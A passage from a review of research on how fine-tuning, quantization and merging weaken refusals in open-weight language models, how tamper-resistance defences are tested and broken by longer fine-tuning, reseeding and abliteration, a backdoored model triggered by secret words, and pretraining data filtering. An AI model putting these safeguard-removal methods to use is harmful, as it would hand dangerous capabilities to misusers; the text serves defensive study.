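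Other research has produced different results for maths. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites a finding that lists, bullet points and mathematical formats do the most harm, and *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that the same maths problems made Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B less safe. Cao and colleagues also found one exception, OLMo 2 13B, where the share of harmful requests the model answered rose by 23 to 35 points after training on the maths problems. The effect seems to depend on the model as well as the data, so a company can't assume that a dataset is safe because it did no harm to another model.

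Repeating the same training with only a different random seed can change how many harmful requests a model answers. Cao and colleagues found that the share typically varied by 5 percentage points across three runs, and in one case by 26.

The training method also affects how much safety is lost. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, trained all the weights of Llama 3.1 8B on 100 Alpaca examples, and the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. With LoRA, the share was 2.4% after 100 examples but 44.8% after 5,000. These were harsh settings, with five passes through the data. Full training on the 100 examples also lowered the model's MMLU score from 68.6% to 55.0%, which a company would probably notice.

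Removing the worst examples from a fine-tuning dataset helps only a little. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) argues that unusual examples in harmless datasets cause a disproportionate share of the safety loss. Guo and colleagues used its method to pick the 100 Alpaca examples that should have been least dangerous. Llama 3.1 8B still answered 66.7% of harmful requests after training on them, compared with 76.2% after training on 100 random examples.

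Companies often find that a model refuses reasonable requests, and an obvious fix is to train it on good answers to those requests. This data is harmless but needs particular care, because training on it can also lead the model to answer harmful requests. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) studies when this happens.

### Why refusals are easy to lose

Refusal training may change little beyond the first few words of an answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) calls this "shallow safety alignment". It would explain why jailbreaks such as GCG only need to get a model to start its answer by agreeing. The answers in datasets like Alpaca get straight to the task, so fine-tuning on them makes a model more likely to start its own answers that way.

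Guo and colleagues tested this by starting each answer with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry". They had given one version of Llama 3.1 8B extra safety training on about 10,000 examples before fine-tuning it on Alpaca. The phrase cut the share of harmful requests the model answered from 59.6% to 2.1%. In a version with only 256 extra safety examples, the share fell from 85.7% to 34.9%, so the opening words don't fully explain the loss of safety.

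To find what had changed inside the models, Cao and colleagues trained probes to distinguish harmful from harmless requests using each original model's activations, then applied the same probes to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probes still separated the two groups almost perfectly in all 138 versions. But at the last token before the answer, they missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the versions with weakened refusals. The more harmful requests a version answered, the weaker the separation at that point. Fine-tuning therefore seems to preserve the information that a request is harmful but weaken its effect on the answer, although probes can detect only whether the information is present, not how the model uses it.

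Another explanation concerns which weights the training changes. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that safe behaviour depends heavily on a few directions in the space of possible weight changes. If these directions act independently, the damage from a small change is roughly:

damage ≈ ½(F₁d₁² + F₂d₂² + …)

Here *d* is how far training moves the weights in a direction, *F* is how sensitive the model's safe answers are to that movement, and the damage is the drop in the average log-probability of those answers. If *F* is 100 in one direction and 0.01 in another, a *d* of 0.1 causes damage of 0.5 in the first direction and 0.00005 in the second.

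Springer and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, training a model on an unrelated task will make its weights drift in directions that damage safety, even though the model has billions of weights and few directions are harmful. This happens because the direction of training changes as the weights change. Early in training, the damage then grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time, so doubling the time could multiply the damage by 16. The proof assumes, among other things, that the original model's safe behaviour was already optimal.

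The experiments tested the role of overlap but not the growth rate. They scored seven datasets by how far fine-tuning on each one moved a model along its sensitive directions. When fine-tuning updated all the weights, the score was generally higher for datasets that made the model more harmful, including bad medical advice and risky financial advice. The score is not yet a dependable warning, because it missed a set of Alpaca examples chosen to be damaging and didn't predict harm after LoRA training, which many companies use.

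### Preventing and repairing the damage

The simplest precaution is to mix refusals into the training data. Qi and colleagues added harmful requests paired with refusals to the Alpaca dataset before fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on it. With 250 of these examples, the fine-tuned model gave harmful answers 21.8% of the time, compared with 31.8% without them. Using 1,000 examples didn't help further (22.1%), and both rates were well above the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning.

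Repairing a model after fine-tuning worked better in tests by Guo and colleagues. Ten safety examples brought the rate of harmful answers back to 0% in models fine-tuned on 100 Alpaca examples, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. The repaired models mostly kept their general ability, though one version lost 10.6 points on a test of yes-or-no questions. A company would also need to check that the repaired model hadn't begun refusing harmless requests.

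A company without safety data can average the model's weights from before and after fine-tuning. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) reports that this reduces the loss of safety and improves performance on the new task. *Unforgotten Safety* instead adapts methods from continual learning, the study of how to teach a model new tasks without erasing old ones.

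### What rounding does to refusals

Chat models on phones and laptops are usually 4-bit copies, according to Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values, so the software divides each weight by a step size, rounds to the nearest whole number and multiplies back:

stored weight = s × round(w / s)

Suppose the step size *s* is 0.1 and refusal training has raised a weight from 0.412 to 0.437. Both values round to 0.4, so the 4-bit copy loses the change. An 8-bit weight can take 256 values, spaced about 0.006 apart, so the two values stay distinct.

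Rounding can also enlarge a change. If refusal training had raised the weight from 0.437 to 0.462, the stored value would go from 0.4 to 0.5, four times the original change. Refusal training adjusts many weights, and rounding erases some of the adjustments and enlarges others. A 4-bit copy could lose refusals this way, so it has to be tested to find out whether it has.

Kaya tested 4-bit copies of three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters and found that one complied with harmful requests more often than its original in one test, while another complied less often in a different test. In the first test, each answer began with eight tokens of a compliant reply. The 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5 3B continued into harmful content 24.2% of the time, compared with 18.0% for the original. The increase was 19.4 points when measured by human ratings, though with a wide margin of error (6.0 to 33.4). The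 second test used jailbreak prompts, and the 4-bit copy of Llama 3.2 3B complied with 34.8% of them, down from 45.0% for the original. But the copy also refused more harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks, so this was not a clear gain in safety. Qwen3 4B showed no significant change in either test.

None of the 8-bit copies became significantly more or less likely to comply. Their answers to individual requests changed, with 3% to 10% of requests receiving a different rating in the first test, but the changes cancelled out. Someone comparing a handful of answers before and after quantization could easily mistake this variation for a real effect.

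Kaya tested whether any errors of the same size would have the same effect, by adding random errors as large as the rounding errors and by shuffling the real ones. On average these had almost no effect. Reversing the sign of the real errors reversed the change in behaviour, so the result depends on exactly how each weight is rounded. This may explain why a format can be safe for one model and not for another. Q4_K_M, a llama.cpp format, changed neither Qwen2.5 nor Llama 3.2, but another format with the same number of bits per weight did affect Qwen2.5. Kaya also cites an audit in which some formats changed refusal rates by up to 57 points, while Q4_K_M never changed them by more than 3.

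*Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports larger losses, but three of the four quantization methods tested also fine-tune the model. Llama 2 7B originally answered 0.3% of harmful requests. After quantization with harmless training data, the 4-bit versions answered 16.9% to 42.3% and the 8-bit versions 15.1% to 41.7%. If rounding were the main cause, the 8-bit versions should have done much better, so most of the loss probably came from the fine-tuning.

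The remaining method, AWQ, involves no fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues tested it with sampling settings that make a model's answers more random, which led even the original Llama 2 7B to answer 29.8% of harmful requests. The 4-bit version answered 37.1% and the 8-bit version 35.5%. In a separate comparison, AWQ versions answered 10.5% at 8 bits, 17.4% at 4 bits and 38.6% at 2 bits. The safety losses at 8 bits conflict with Kaya's results, perhaps because the models and tests differed. Both studies suggest that 8-bit copies carry less risk than 4-bit ones.

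Chen and colleagues also developed a repair called Q-resafe. The original and quantized models answer the same prompts, and Q-resafe then trains the quantized model to prefer the original's answers to its own. To save time and preserve ability, it updates only the weights that matter most for safety, estimating each weight's importance as the absolute value of the product of the weight and its gradient. Updating 60% of the weights cut the rate of harmful answers in a 4-bit Llama 2 7B from 42.2% to 1.8% and took 1.2 hours on a graphics chip. Ordinary preference training did about as well but took 3.8 hours.

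For quantization methods that don't involve fine-tuning, Q-resafe keeps the important weights at 16 bits and rounds the rest. In one test, the original model answered 29.8% of harmful requests, the 4-bit AWQ version 37.1%, and the Q-resafe version 30.6%.

### How merging affects refusals

Merging lets people add a skill such as maths to a chat model without any training. The software subtracts the chat model's weights from those of a specialist version and adds some fraction of the difference back:

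merged weight = chat weight + λ × (specialist weight − chat weight)

If refusal training raised a weight from 0.40 to 0.44 and the specialist's weight has gone back to 0.40, a merge with λ = 0.5 gives 0.42, which keeps half of the original increase. A specialist that kept its refusals would have a weight close to 0.44, so the merge would lose little of that increase.

*When Skills Meet Safety* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) credits Hammoud and colleagues with showing in 2024 that simple merging can make a safe model less safe. As a remedy, Hammoud and colleagues generated safety examples and used them to tune each merge, but this work has to be repeated whenever the models being merged change.

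Later results are more mixed. Ma and colleagues made 120 merges from three chat models, adding either a maths skill or a model with its refusals removed. They varied the merging method and the fraction added, and tested each merge on 400 harmful requests.

| Chat model | Harmful requests answered before merging | After adding maths | After adding the model without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20% | As low as 9% | Up to 61% |
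| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | As low as 7% | Up to 54% |
| Mistral 7B | 48% | 51% to 65% | 51% to 65% |

Adding the maths skill never made Qwen or Llama answer more harmful requests. The apparent improvement in safety is mostly an error in scoring requests for copyrighted text. Mistral, which already had weak refusals, answered more harmful requests whichever model was added. The four merging methods gave nearly identical results, so the choice of models mattered much more than the choice of method.

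Merging a chat model with its own pretrained version can also weaken its refusals. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) tested such merges with Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B. Scores on a test of toxic text fell to about the pretrained model's level, while scores on a test of hazardous knowledge barely moved, as one would expect if that knowledge comes from pretraining. The paper argues that such a merge adds no new risk because the pretrained model is already public. That may be true of deliberate misuse, but a company could still deploy a merged model in the mistaken belief that it is a safe chat model.

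Safety-aware merging is meant to keep the weights that refusals depend on. *LED-Merging* (2025) combined a chat version of Llama 3 8B, which answered 21.5% of harmful requests, with a programming version that answered 61.25%. The merged model answered 14.75%. Merging can still weaken the skill being added. When LED-Merging combined the chat model with a maths specialist instead, the result solved 52% of school maths problems, compared with 79% for the specialist alone.

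Ma and colleagues propose checking models before merging them. They compare a chat model with an abliterated copy to find the weight changes that remove refusals, then measure how much another model's changes overlap with them. This measure identified other abliterated models, and removing the overlap prevented the safety loss without reducing ability. The method can't prevent losses like the one the maths skill caused in Mistral, because the overlap didn't cause that loss.

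### Why hosted developers meet this less

Hosted models can also lose safety through these changes, as GPT-3.5 Turbo's results show. But a developer that fine-tunes or quantizes its own hosted model can test the result before anyone uses it. When customers request fine-tuning, the developer can add safety examples to their data, test the resulting model and keep its usual filters running. If the developer misses a problem, it can withdraw that version.

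The developer of an open-weight model typically tests the version it publishes, but other people then produce versions it has never seen. Ma and colleagues say that public sites host tens of thousands of merges alone. A good test result for one version doesn't reliably carry over to another, because repeating a training run with a new random seed can change the outcome and each rounding format can behave differently. Someone has to test each finished file to know how well the model refuses harmful requests.

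Developers can take some steps before release to limit accidental safety loss. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes removing selected weights before fine-tuning on the Dolly dataset. Compared with unmodified versions, this lowered harmfulness scores after fine-tuning by 88% in Llama 3.1 8B, 59% in Qwen2.5 14B and 32% in Qwen2.5 32B. The protection was weakest in the largest model, which is discouraging because the strongest open-weight models are far larger.

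Extra refusal training before release is less promising. When Guo and colleagues added 10,000 examples, the rate of harmful answers after fine-tuning fell from 75.4% to 59.6% in Llama 3.1 8B but rose from 63.6% to 67.5% in Qwen2.5 7B. Developers have also tried to make refusals withstand deliberate fine-tuning, and a method that worked might preserve them when someone modifies a model carelessly.

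A developer can spare many users the risk of quantization by publishing its own tested 4-bit and 8-bit versions. It could also supply a set of safety examples and a refusal test with the weights. Qi and colleagues suggest that open-source training software mix in safety data by default, which would help companies that don't know about the problem.

The other remedies depend on whoever modifies the model. Only the person fine-tuning a model can choose the training settings, repair the result or compare its refusals with the original's. Q-resafe and safety-aware merging also help only if the modifier uses them. None of this is expensive by the standards of AI development, but the modifier has to know that changes made without harmful intent can weaken refusals.

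Someone who downloads a modified model can test it too, but testing detects accidental safety loss more reliably than sabotage. Qi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that gave harmful answers to 4.2% of ordinary harmful requests. When they added three secret words to each request, the figure rose to 63.3%.

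## Training models to resist tampering

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't inspect the examples people later train the model on, and as few as ten harmful examples can undo many of its refusals. Researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive deliberate fine-tuning of this kind. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) reviewed fifteen such defences in *A Few Steps Further*, twelve of them from 2025 or 2026. In independent tests, most have delayed attackers without stopping them, and those that held up best also made the model noticeably less capable.

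### Tamper resistance as a cost

Tamper resistance is the effort it takes to undo a safeguard stored in the weights. Researchers measure it in harmful examples, training steps, computing power or money. A model can resist jailbreaks without resisting tampering, or the reverse. In the talk *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Mazeika (2024) noted that Llama 2 resisted attacks on its input quite well but lost its safeguards after a couple of steps of fine-tuning.

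A step is one update to the weights, calculated from a batch of examples. Papers usually report the number of steps, but batch sizes vary so much that step counts are hard to compare. Zloczower and colleagues ran attacks of 3,375 steps with eight examples in each batch, or 27,000 examples counting repeats. An attack of only 1,000 steps uses more examples, 64,000, if each batch has 64.

No defence can resist tampering indefinitely, because the developer has to settle on it before release and the attacker can then train for as long as it takes. The most a defence can usefully do is make its removal as expensive as training a similar model from scratch. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024), the paper Mazeika was presenting, excludes attackers who would spend a large fraction of the original pretraining compute, since they could train their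 own model without safeguards.

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2025) compares evaluating tamper resistance to rating a safe. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand 15 minutes of attack by an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools. A claim about tamper resistance likewise means little unless it specifies the attacker's tools and budget.

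### Unlearning and disrupted representations

Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge of a subject from a trained model. The developer needs a "forget set" of texts on the subject and a "retain set" of other texts. One method, LLMU, trains the model to predict the forget set worse while preserving its performance on the retain set. Another, RMU, pushes the model's activations on the forget set towards random values, so that later layers receive no useful input.

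Two related defences change a model's activations on harmful text. Circuit breakers train the model until its activations on harmful inputs are at right angles to the original model's. Representation noising, or RepNoise, pushes the activations for harmful questions and answers towards random noise at every layer.

Fine-tuning reverses most of this. Tamirisa and colleagues tested several methods on Llama 3 8B with the biosecurity part of WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and hacking. The questions test expert knowledge related to weapons, not the dangerous details themselves. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, where guessing would score 25%. The attacked scores are averages over 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long.

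| Defence | Biosecurity questions, before attack | Biosecurity questions, after attack | Other subjects (MMLU), before attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5 | 70.5 | 67.3 |
| LLMU | 29.9 | 61.3 | 65.5 |
| RMU | 31.2 | 64.9 | 65.8 |
| TAR | 28.1 | 35.2 | 54.7 |

LLMU and RMU barely reduced the model's general ability, but most of the lost knowledge came back, which suggests that they had mainly hidden it. Circuit breakers did even worse as a defence against tampering. After five fine-tuning attacks, the protected Llama 3 8B answered an average of 84.8% of harmful requests, compared with 72.5% for the unprotected version.

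### Training against a simulated attacker

TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, is the method that Tamirisa and colleagues developed. It runs fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the model so that they fail. The developer first applies an ordinary unlearning method, then repeats these steps 750 times:

1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy on data an attacker might use, for 64 steps. This is the inner loop.
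2. Measure how unsafe the attacked copy has become, and calculate which change to the weights would have made the attack less successful.
3. Apply that change to the original model, together with one that preserves its general ability, and discard the copy. This is the outer loop.

The outer loop looks for weights θ that minimise:

λ₁ × average of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × L_retain(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack, and the average is over different attacks. L_TR is low if the attacked copy is still safe. L_retain is low if the model predicts ordinary text well and its activations on that text have barely moved. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ balance the two goals, and Tamirisa and colleagues used 4 and 1 for biosecurity.

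TAR treats a 64-step attack as a fixed shift in the weights, because working out exactly how the original weights affect the attack's result would take a great deal of computation. It calculates the gradient at the shifted weights and applies it to the original ones.

The results depended on the choice of L_TR. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried to make the attacker's training loss as high as possible, the loss rose sharply in the first few steps of an attack and then quickly fell. They had more success rewarding the attacked copy for being uncertain about the next token, which eventually blocked the simulated attack at all 64 steps. For refusals, they used a loss that rewards the copy for preferring a refusal to a harmful answer. This gave a smaller gain, and attacks still succeeded 63.9% of the time on average after tampering.

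TAR simulates new attacks at every outer step, so making them longer would take a lot of compute. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, which runs one long attack, records the resulting shift in the weights, and reuses it for many defensive updates. In the paper's tests, fine-tuning on one harmful dataset raised the attack success rate to 56.0% in a model with ordinary safety training, 91.2% with TAR and 18.2% with PATCHER. With another dataset, the rates were 76.1%, 97.0% and 71.4%, so PATCHER's advantage over ordinary safety training depended heavily on the attacker's dataset.

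### Self-destructing models

A tampered model is useful to an attacker only if it still works well. Self-destructing models are therefore trained so that harmful fine-tuning succeeds but damages their other abilities.

Training moves a model's weights in the direction that lowers the loss on the training data. SEAM tries to make the direction that lowers the loss on harmful answers also raise the loss on ordinary ones. It does this by minimising the cosine similarity between the gradients of the two losses. Suppose a model had only two weights, with a harmful gradient of (3, 1) and an ordinary gradient of (−2, −1). An attacker taking a step of size 0.1 to lower the harmful loss would change the weights by (−0.3, −0.1). The harmful loss would fall by about 1.0, but the ordinary loss would rise by about 0.7.

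CTRAP simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning and trains the resulting model to answer general conversation with a fixed error message. SDD trains a model to answer harmful requests with fluent text about something else. The aim is that an attacker who trains this habit away will also damage the model's ability to follow instructions.

Zloczower and colleagues found that the damage can be small. They attacked a version of the chat model Zephyr 7B protected by CTRAP and rated its answers with StrongREJECT, an automatic judge that scores from 0 to 1 how useful an answer is for a harmful request. The attack raised the score from 0.028 to 0.521 and lowered average accuracy on four ability tests only from 57.4% to 50.1%, a loss many attackers would accept.

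### What happened when others repeated the tests

RepNoise's developers reported that their model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on as many as 10,000 harmful examples. Qi and colleagues repeated the attack with the same model, code and settings, but shuffled the training examples. At two of the three learning rates, the most harmful of five runs left the protected model almost as harmful as an unprotected model after the same attack. An attacker could therefore defeat RepNoise by repeating the attack a few times.

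Changing the random seed also made TAR fail. The version of the TAR paper that Qi and colleagues examined claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps, but the current version claims resistance to hundreds. Across the field, according to Casper and colleagues, developers often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred steps at most.

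Zloczower and colleagues tested the simplest way to strengthen a fine-tuning attack, which is to train for longer. They applied six defences to four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then fine-tuned each protected model on 9,000 harmful examples at three different learning rates, in separate runs. All 72 runs made the model more harmful, raising its StrongREJECT score by 0.372 on average. On Llama 3.1 8B at the highest learning rate, the protected models finished with scores between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the unprotected model.

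A defence called VAA kept Zephyr's score below 0.07 throughout, but even before any attack it cut the model's accuracy on ability tests from 66.4% to 42.5%. Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack with only one random seed and did not test TAR, SEAM or RepNoise.

Newer defences have not necessarily been tested against stronger attacks. *Gradient Immunity*, a paper from August 2026, describes a low-budget attack that retrains only a model's last five layers, although someone with the weights can retrain every layer.

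### TamperBench and its 21 models

Defences are hard to compare because their developers test them with different attacks and metrics. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built a common test and ran it on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. Five were versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had already protected.

The test includes nine attacks. Two fine-tune the model on harmless data, to represent careless users. Six fine-tune it on harmful data in various ways, and the last alters the model's internal representation of a request without changing the weights. Hossain and colleagues tried 40 settings for each combination of model and attack. They kept the one that produced the highest StrongREJECT score without lowering the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by more than a tenth. Without this limit, the search can pick settings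 that badly damage the model. For example, one attack cut Qwen3 8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%.

Every model reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one attack. Mistral 7B Instruct was among the worst, at 0.90, though it already scored 0.64 before tampering. Unprotected models with 7 or 8 billion parameters all reached between 0.86 and 0.90. The version of Llama 3 8B protected by TAR reached about 0.76, compared with 0.88 for the unprotected version. The benefit was larger when a second automatic judge did the scoring. By that measure, the TAR model averaged 0.41 across the harmful attacks and the unprotected one averaged 0.76.

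The most effective attack was usually jailbreak-tuning, which trains a model to comply with a particular kind of jailbreak. One form of it produced the highest score on 14 of the 21 models, with an average of 0.84. Simpler methods were nearly as effective, with averages of 0.82 for ordinary harmful fine-tuning and 0.81 for LoRA.

The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* publicised these results in August 2026. The models it describes as "leading" are hundreds of times smaller than the strongest open-weight models. Hossain and colleagues also ran a few attacks on larger models and found no sign that size helps a model resist them. Training on 64 harmful examples brought Llama 3 70B to a score of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

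Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three models. Most had almost no effect on the average score for harmful attacks, and TAR lowered it on only one model, from 0.85 to 0.79. Some helped against a much weaker attack, which trained the model for at most 64 steps on data that was 2% harmful. After they tuned the defence Booster for this weaker attack, it cut Qwen3 8B's score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. The weaker attack is closer to what happens when a company trains on data containing a few bad examples, so these defences may be more useful against carelessness than against deliberate attacks.

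### Attacks that need no training

Most of these defences assume that the attacker will fine-tune the model. Kuo and colleagues showed in May 2026 that abliteration, which needs no training, can often get past them. They protected one copy of Llama 3.1 8B with SEAM and another with TAR, then abliterated both, along with an unprotected copy. On one set of harmful requests, the attack success rate rose from 13% to 85% for the unprotected model, from 2% to 73% for SEAM and from 5% to 26% for TAR.

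These figures again come from trying 96 altered versions, but an attacker may not need that many. Against SEAM, a single version that Kuo and colleagues had selected using other requests succeeded 58% of the time. The same approach succeeded only 6% of the time against TAR. TAR's advantage is less certain on HarmBench, a second set of requests, for which the paper gives two different success rates, 33% and 77%.

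SEAM makes harmful fine-tuning backfire, but abliteration removes refusals without following the gradients that SEAM has shaped. Adding Abliteration-Resistant Tuning to either defence helps only partly. Defences that aim to remove knowledge should be less vulnerable to abliteration, since removing refusals doesn't restore missing facts. However, Kuo and colleagues tested only versions designed to preserve refusals.

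### The loss of general ability

TAR reduced Llama 3 8B's accuracy on unrelated MMLU subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points across the biology, chemistry and hacking versions. The version for refusals scored 6.3 out of 10 on a conversation test, down from 8.1.

Hossain and colleagues measured a much larger loss. The published TAR model scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the original model. Part of the drop occurred because the model often wrote out an answer when asked for a letter, but giving it credit for those answers raised its score only to 24%.

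A developer would find it hard to justify releasing a model with losses like these, since users could choose a competitor's. The losses also make the safety results harder to interpret. TAR and VAA produced some of the best results in outside tests, but both had made their models considerably less capable before any attack. A less capable model may give less useful answers to harmful requests partly because all its answers are less useful.

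### Whether the cost would stop anyone

A defence that withstood thousands of fine-tuning steps might still offer little protection. Casper and colleagues point out that an attack of that length may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. That would deter few people with a serious plan to cause harm.

The full cost may be higher than the cost of one successful run, since an attacker might have to try many settings. If a run cost $30, the 40 trials in TamperBench would cost $1,200. That expense and the technical skill required could each deter a hobbyist. But TamperBench's software is public and automates the search, and AI agents can increasingly do the engineering.

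The cost of an attack also rises with the size of the model. If it rose in proportion to the number of parameters, an attack that costs $30 on a model with 8 billion parameters would cost about $10,500 on Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion. This estimate is rough, because methods such as LoRA reduce the cost and large models often use only some of their weights for each token. It also assumes that a larger model takes as many steps to break as a smaller one, which nobody has established.

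A more basic problem is that only one person has to remove the safeguards, since everyone else can download the altered model. Tamper resistance therefore has to withstand the most capable person willing to publish an altered model, not the typical misuser. It could still delay misuse until such a version appears, and deter people who need a modification that nobody else has shared.

Finding suitable training data may be a more serious obstacle for an attacker than computing power, although Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how serious. Data is no obstacle to removing refusals, since collections of harmful questions and answers are public and a few dozen examples can be enough. Restoring expert knowledge is harder because the attacker has to find accurate texts and recognise which ones matter, and a person who needs a model's help with biology may be unable to do either. This obstacle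 exists only if the model really lacks the knowledge, which is the reason for filtering it out before pretraining instead of trying to make the model unlearn it later. The need for data would also do little to stop a group that includes a biologist.

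## Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Pretraining data filtering aims to keep a model from learning about a dangerous subject by deleting texts on it before training starts. A model that refuses to discuss a dangerous virus may still know a great deal about it, and anyone who removes the refusals gets that knowledge. Filtering is meant to ensure that the knowledge isn't there to begin with. If this works, an attacker must teach the model the subject or supply the facts some other way.

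After release, a private copy of a model has only the safeguards in its weights, so this is when it matters most whether the model lacks dangerous knowledge or just refuses to share it. Filtering the training data and unlearning both aim for a model that lacks the knowledge, but fine-tuning brings back most of what unlearning methods such as RMU seem to remove. Filtering avoids this problem as long as the filter catches the relevant texts.

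The UK AI Security Institute considers the choice of training data one of the two most important techniques for managing open-weight models, along with audits that give testers full access. The institute also helped run the experiment that best supports this view.

### How Deep Ignorance filtered its data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and others on filtered versions. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens with a larger share of instructions and specialist material.

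The filter has two stages. First, a program searches each document for terms on a blocklist, which Llama 3.3 70B compiled from 24,453 documents on biology relevant to weapons. A document with fewer than two of these terms stays in, as 91.58% of the web documents did. A small classifier then reads the rest and removes those it classifies as being about the dangerous subject. This second stage lets the developer keep documents such as a news story that mentions pathogens in passing. The classifier used about 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

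The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist flagged, which came to 8.42% of the web documents and 9.36% of those in the final stage. A milder version used the classifier in the final stage only, and removed 4.96% of the documents there. The filtered models trained on some of the remaining text more than once, so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

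O'Brien and colleagues measured the models' knowledge with the WMDP biosecurity questions. Always choosing the longest of the four options scores 46%, so the researchers made two harder tests. One left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The other hid the options and compared the probability the model gave each answer on its own.

The unfiltered model scored just over 50% on the original questions. The filtered models scored lower than it did on the multiple-choice test, though circuit breakers, a defence added after pretraining, lowered the score further. The filtered models did no better than chance when the options were hidden. Filtering caused no apparent loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

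### Teaching the model what it missed

To test how easily an attacker could restore the missing knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The attack ran for 10,000 steps of 16 passages each, or 160,000 passages counting repeats. The filtered models improved but still scored below the unfiltered one. They withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the models with post-training defences.

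The same amount of fine-tuning on harmless text, in this case Wikipedia articles, restored none of the missing knowledge to the filtered models, whereas circuit breakers quickly stopped working. A company that adapts a filtered model for its own use is therefore unlikely to undo the filtering by accident.

The protection looks weaker against a deliberate attacker when measured by the cost of an attack rather than the number of training steps. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one of these 10,000-step runs costs about $50 in rented computing. They treat such a run as enough to recover the lost knowledge, which overstates what the attack achieved, but even a run several times as long would be cheap.

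Suitable training data could cost the attacker far more. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to create, even though they contain only fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous information. But nobody has measured how good the attacker's data would have to be.

### Supplying the missing text

An attacker can also try to get answers without retraining the model. In one attack, O'Brien and colleagues searched for a change to the model's activations that made it answer 32 sample questions correctly, then applied the same change to other questions. This worked surprisingly well on the multiple-choice test, but not when the options were hidden. They suspect that the change made the model use general tricks for choosing between options. That seems likely, since 32 questions contain very few of the facts the test covers.

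A more serious weakness is that a filtered model can still use the missing information if it appears in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant summary. An agent with a search tool could find such texts itself, so filtering does little to stop it from using information that is easy to find online.

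In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues thought this weakness mattered little, because someone who can find the right paper can read it without the model's help. O'Brien, the lead researcher, has since changed position, writing in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* (2026) that this argument relied too heavily on the chatbots of the time. O'Brien already knows how to program but still benefits enormously from AI agents that run experiments around the clock. Similarly, a capable model could help someone use dangerous information they already have. O'Brien now worries that the original paper made filtering look "too rosy", and considers it insufficient on its own for open-weight models.

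### Evidence from other experiments

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, ran a similar experiment at Anthropic, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They used a classifier to score every document for harmfulness and removed those above a threshold. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed about a third of the model's advantage over chance. The unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance, which makes the effect hard to compare with that in *Deep Ignorance*. The team did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the knowledge.

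Filtering whole documents can miss a dangerous sentence in a harmless article or discard a useful article because of one sentence. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the figure was about 1/30.

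Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect on bigger models, because bigger unfiltered models learned more medicine and filtered ones fell further behind. Fine-tuning could still restore the knowledge. In the largest models, undoing token filtering took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, and undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many. The 1.5-fold advantage is much smaller than the tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance*, though the two experiments used different subjects, defences and measures of success.

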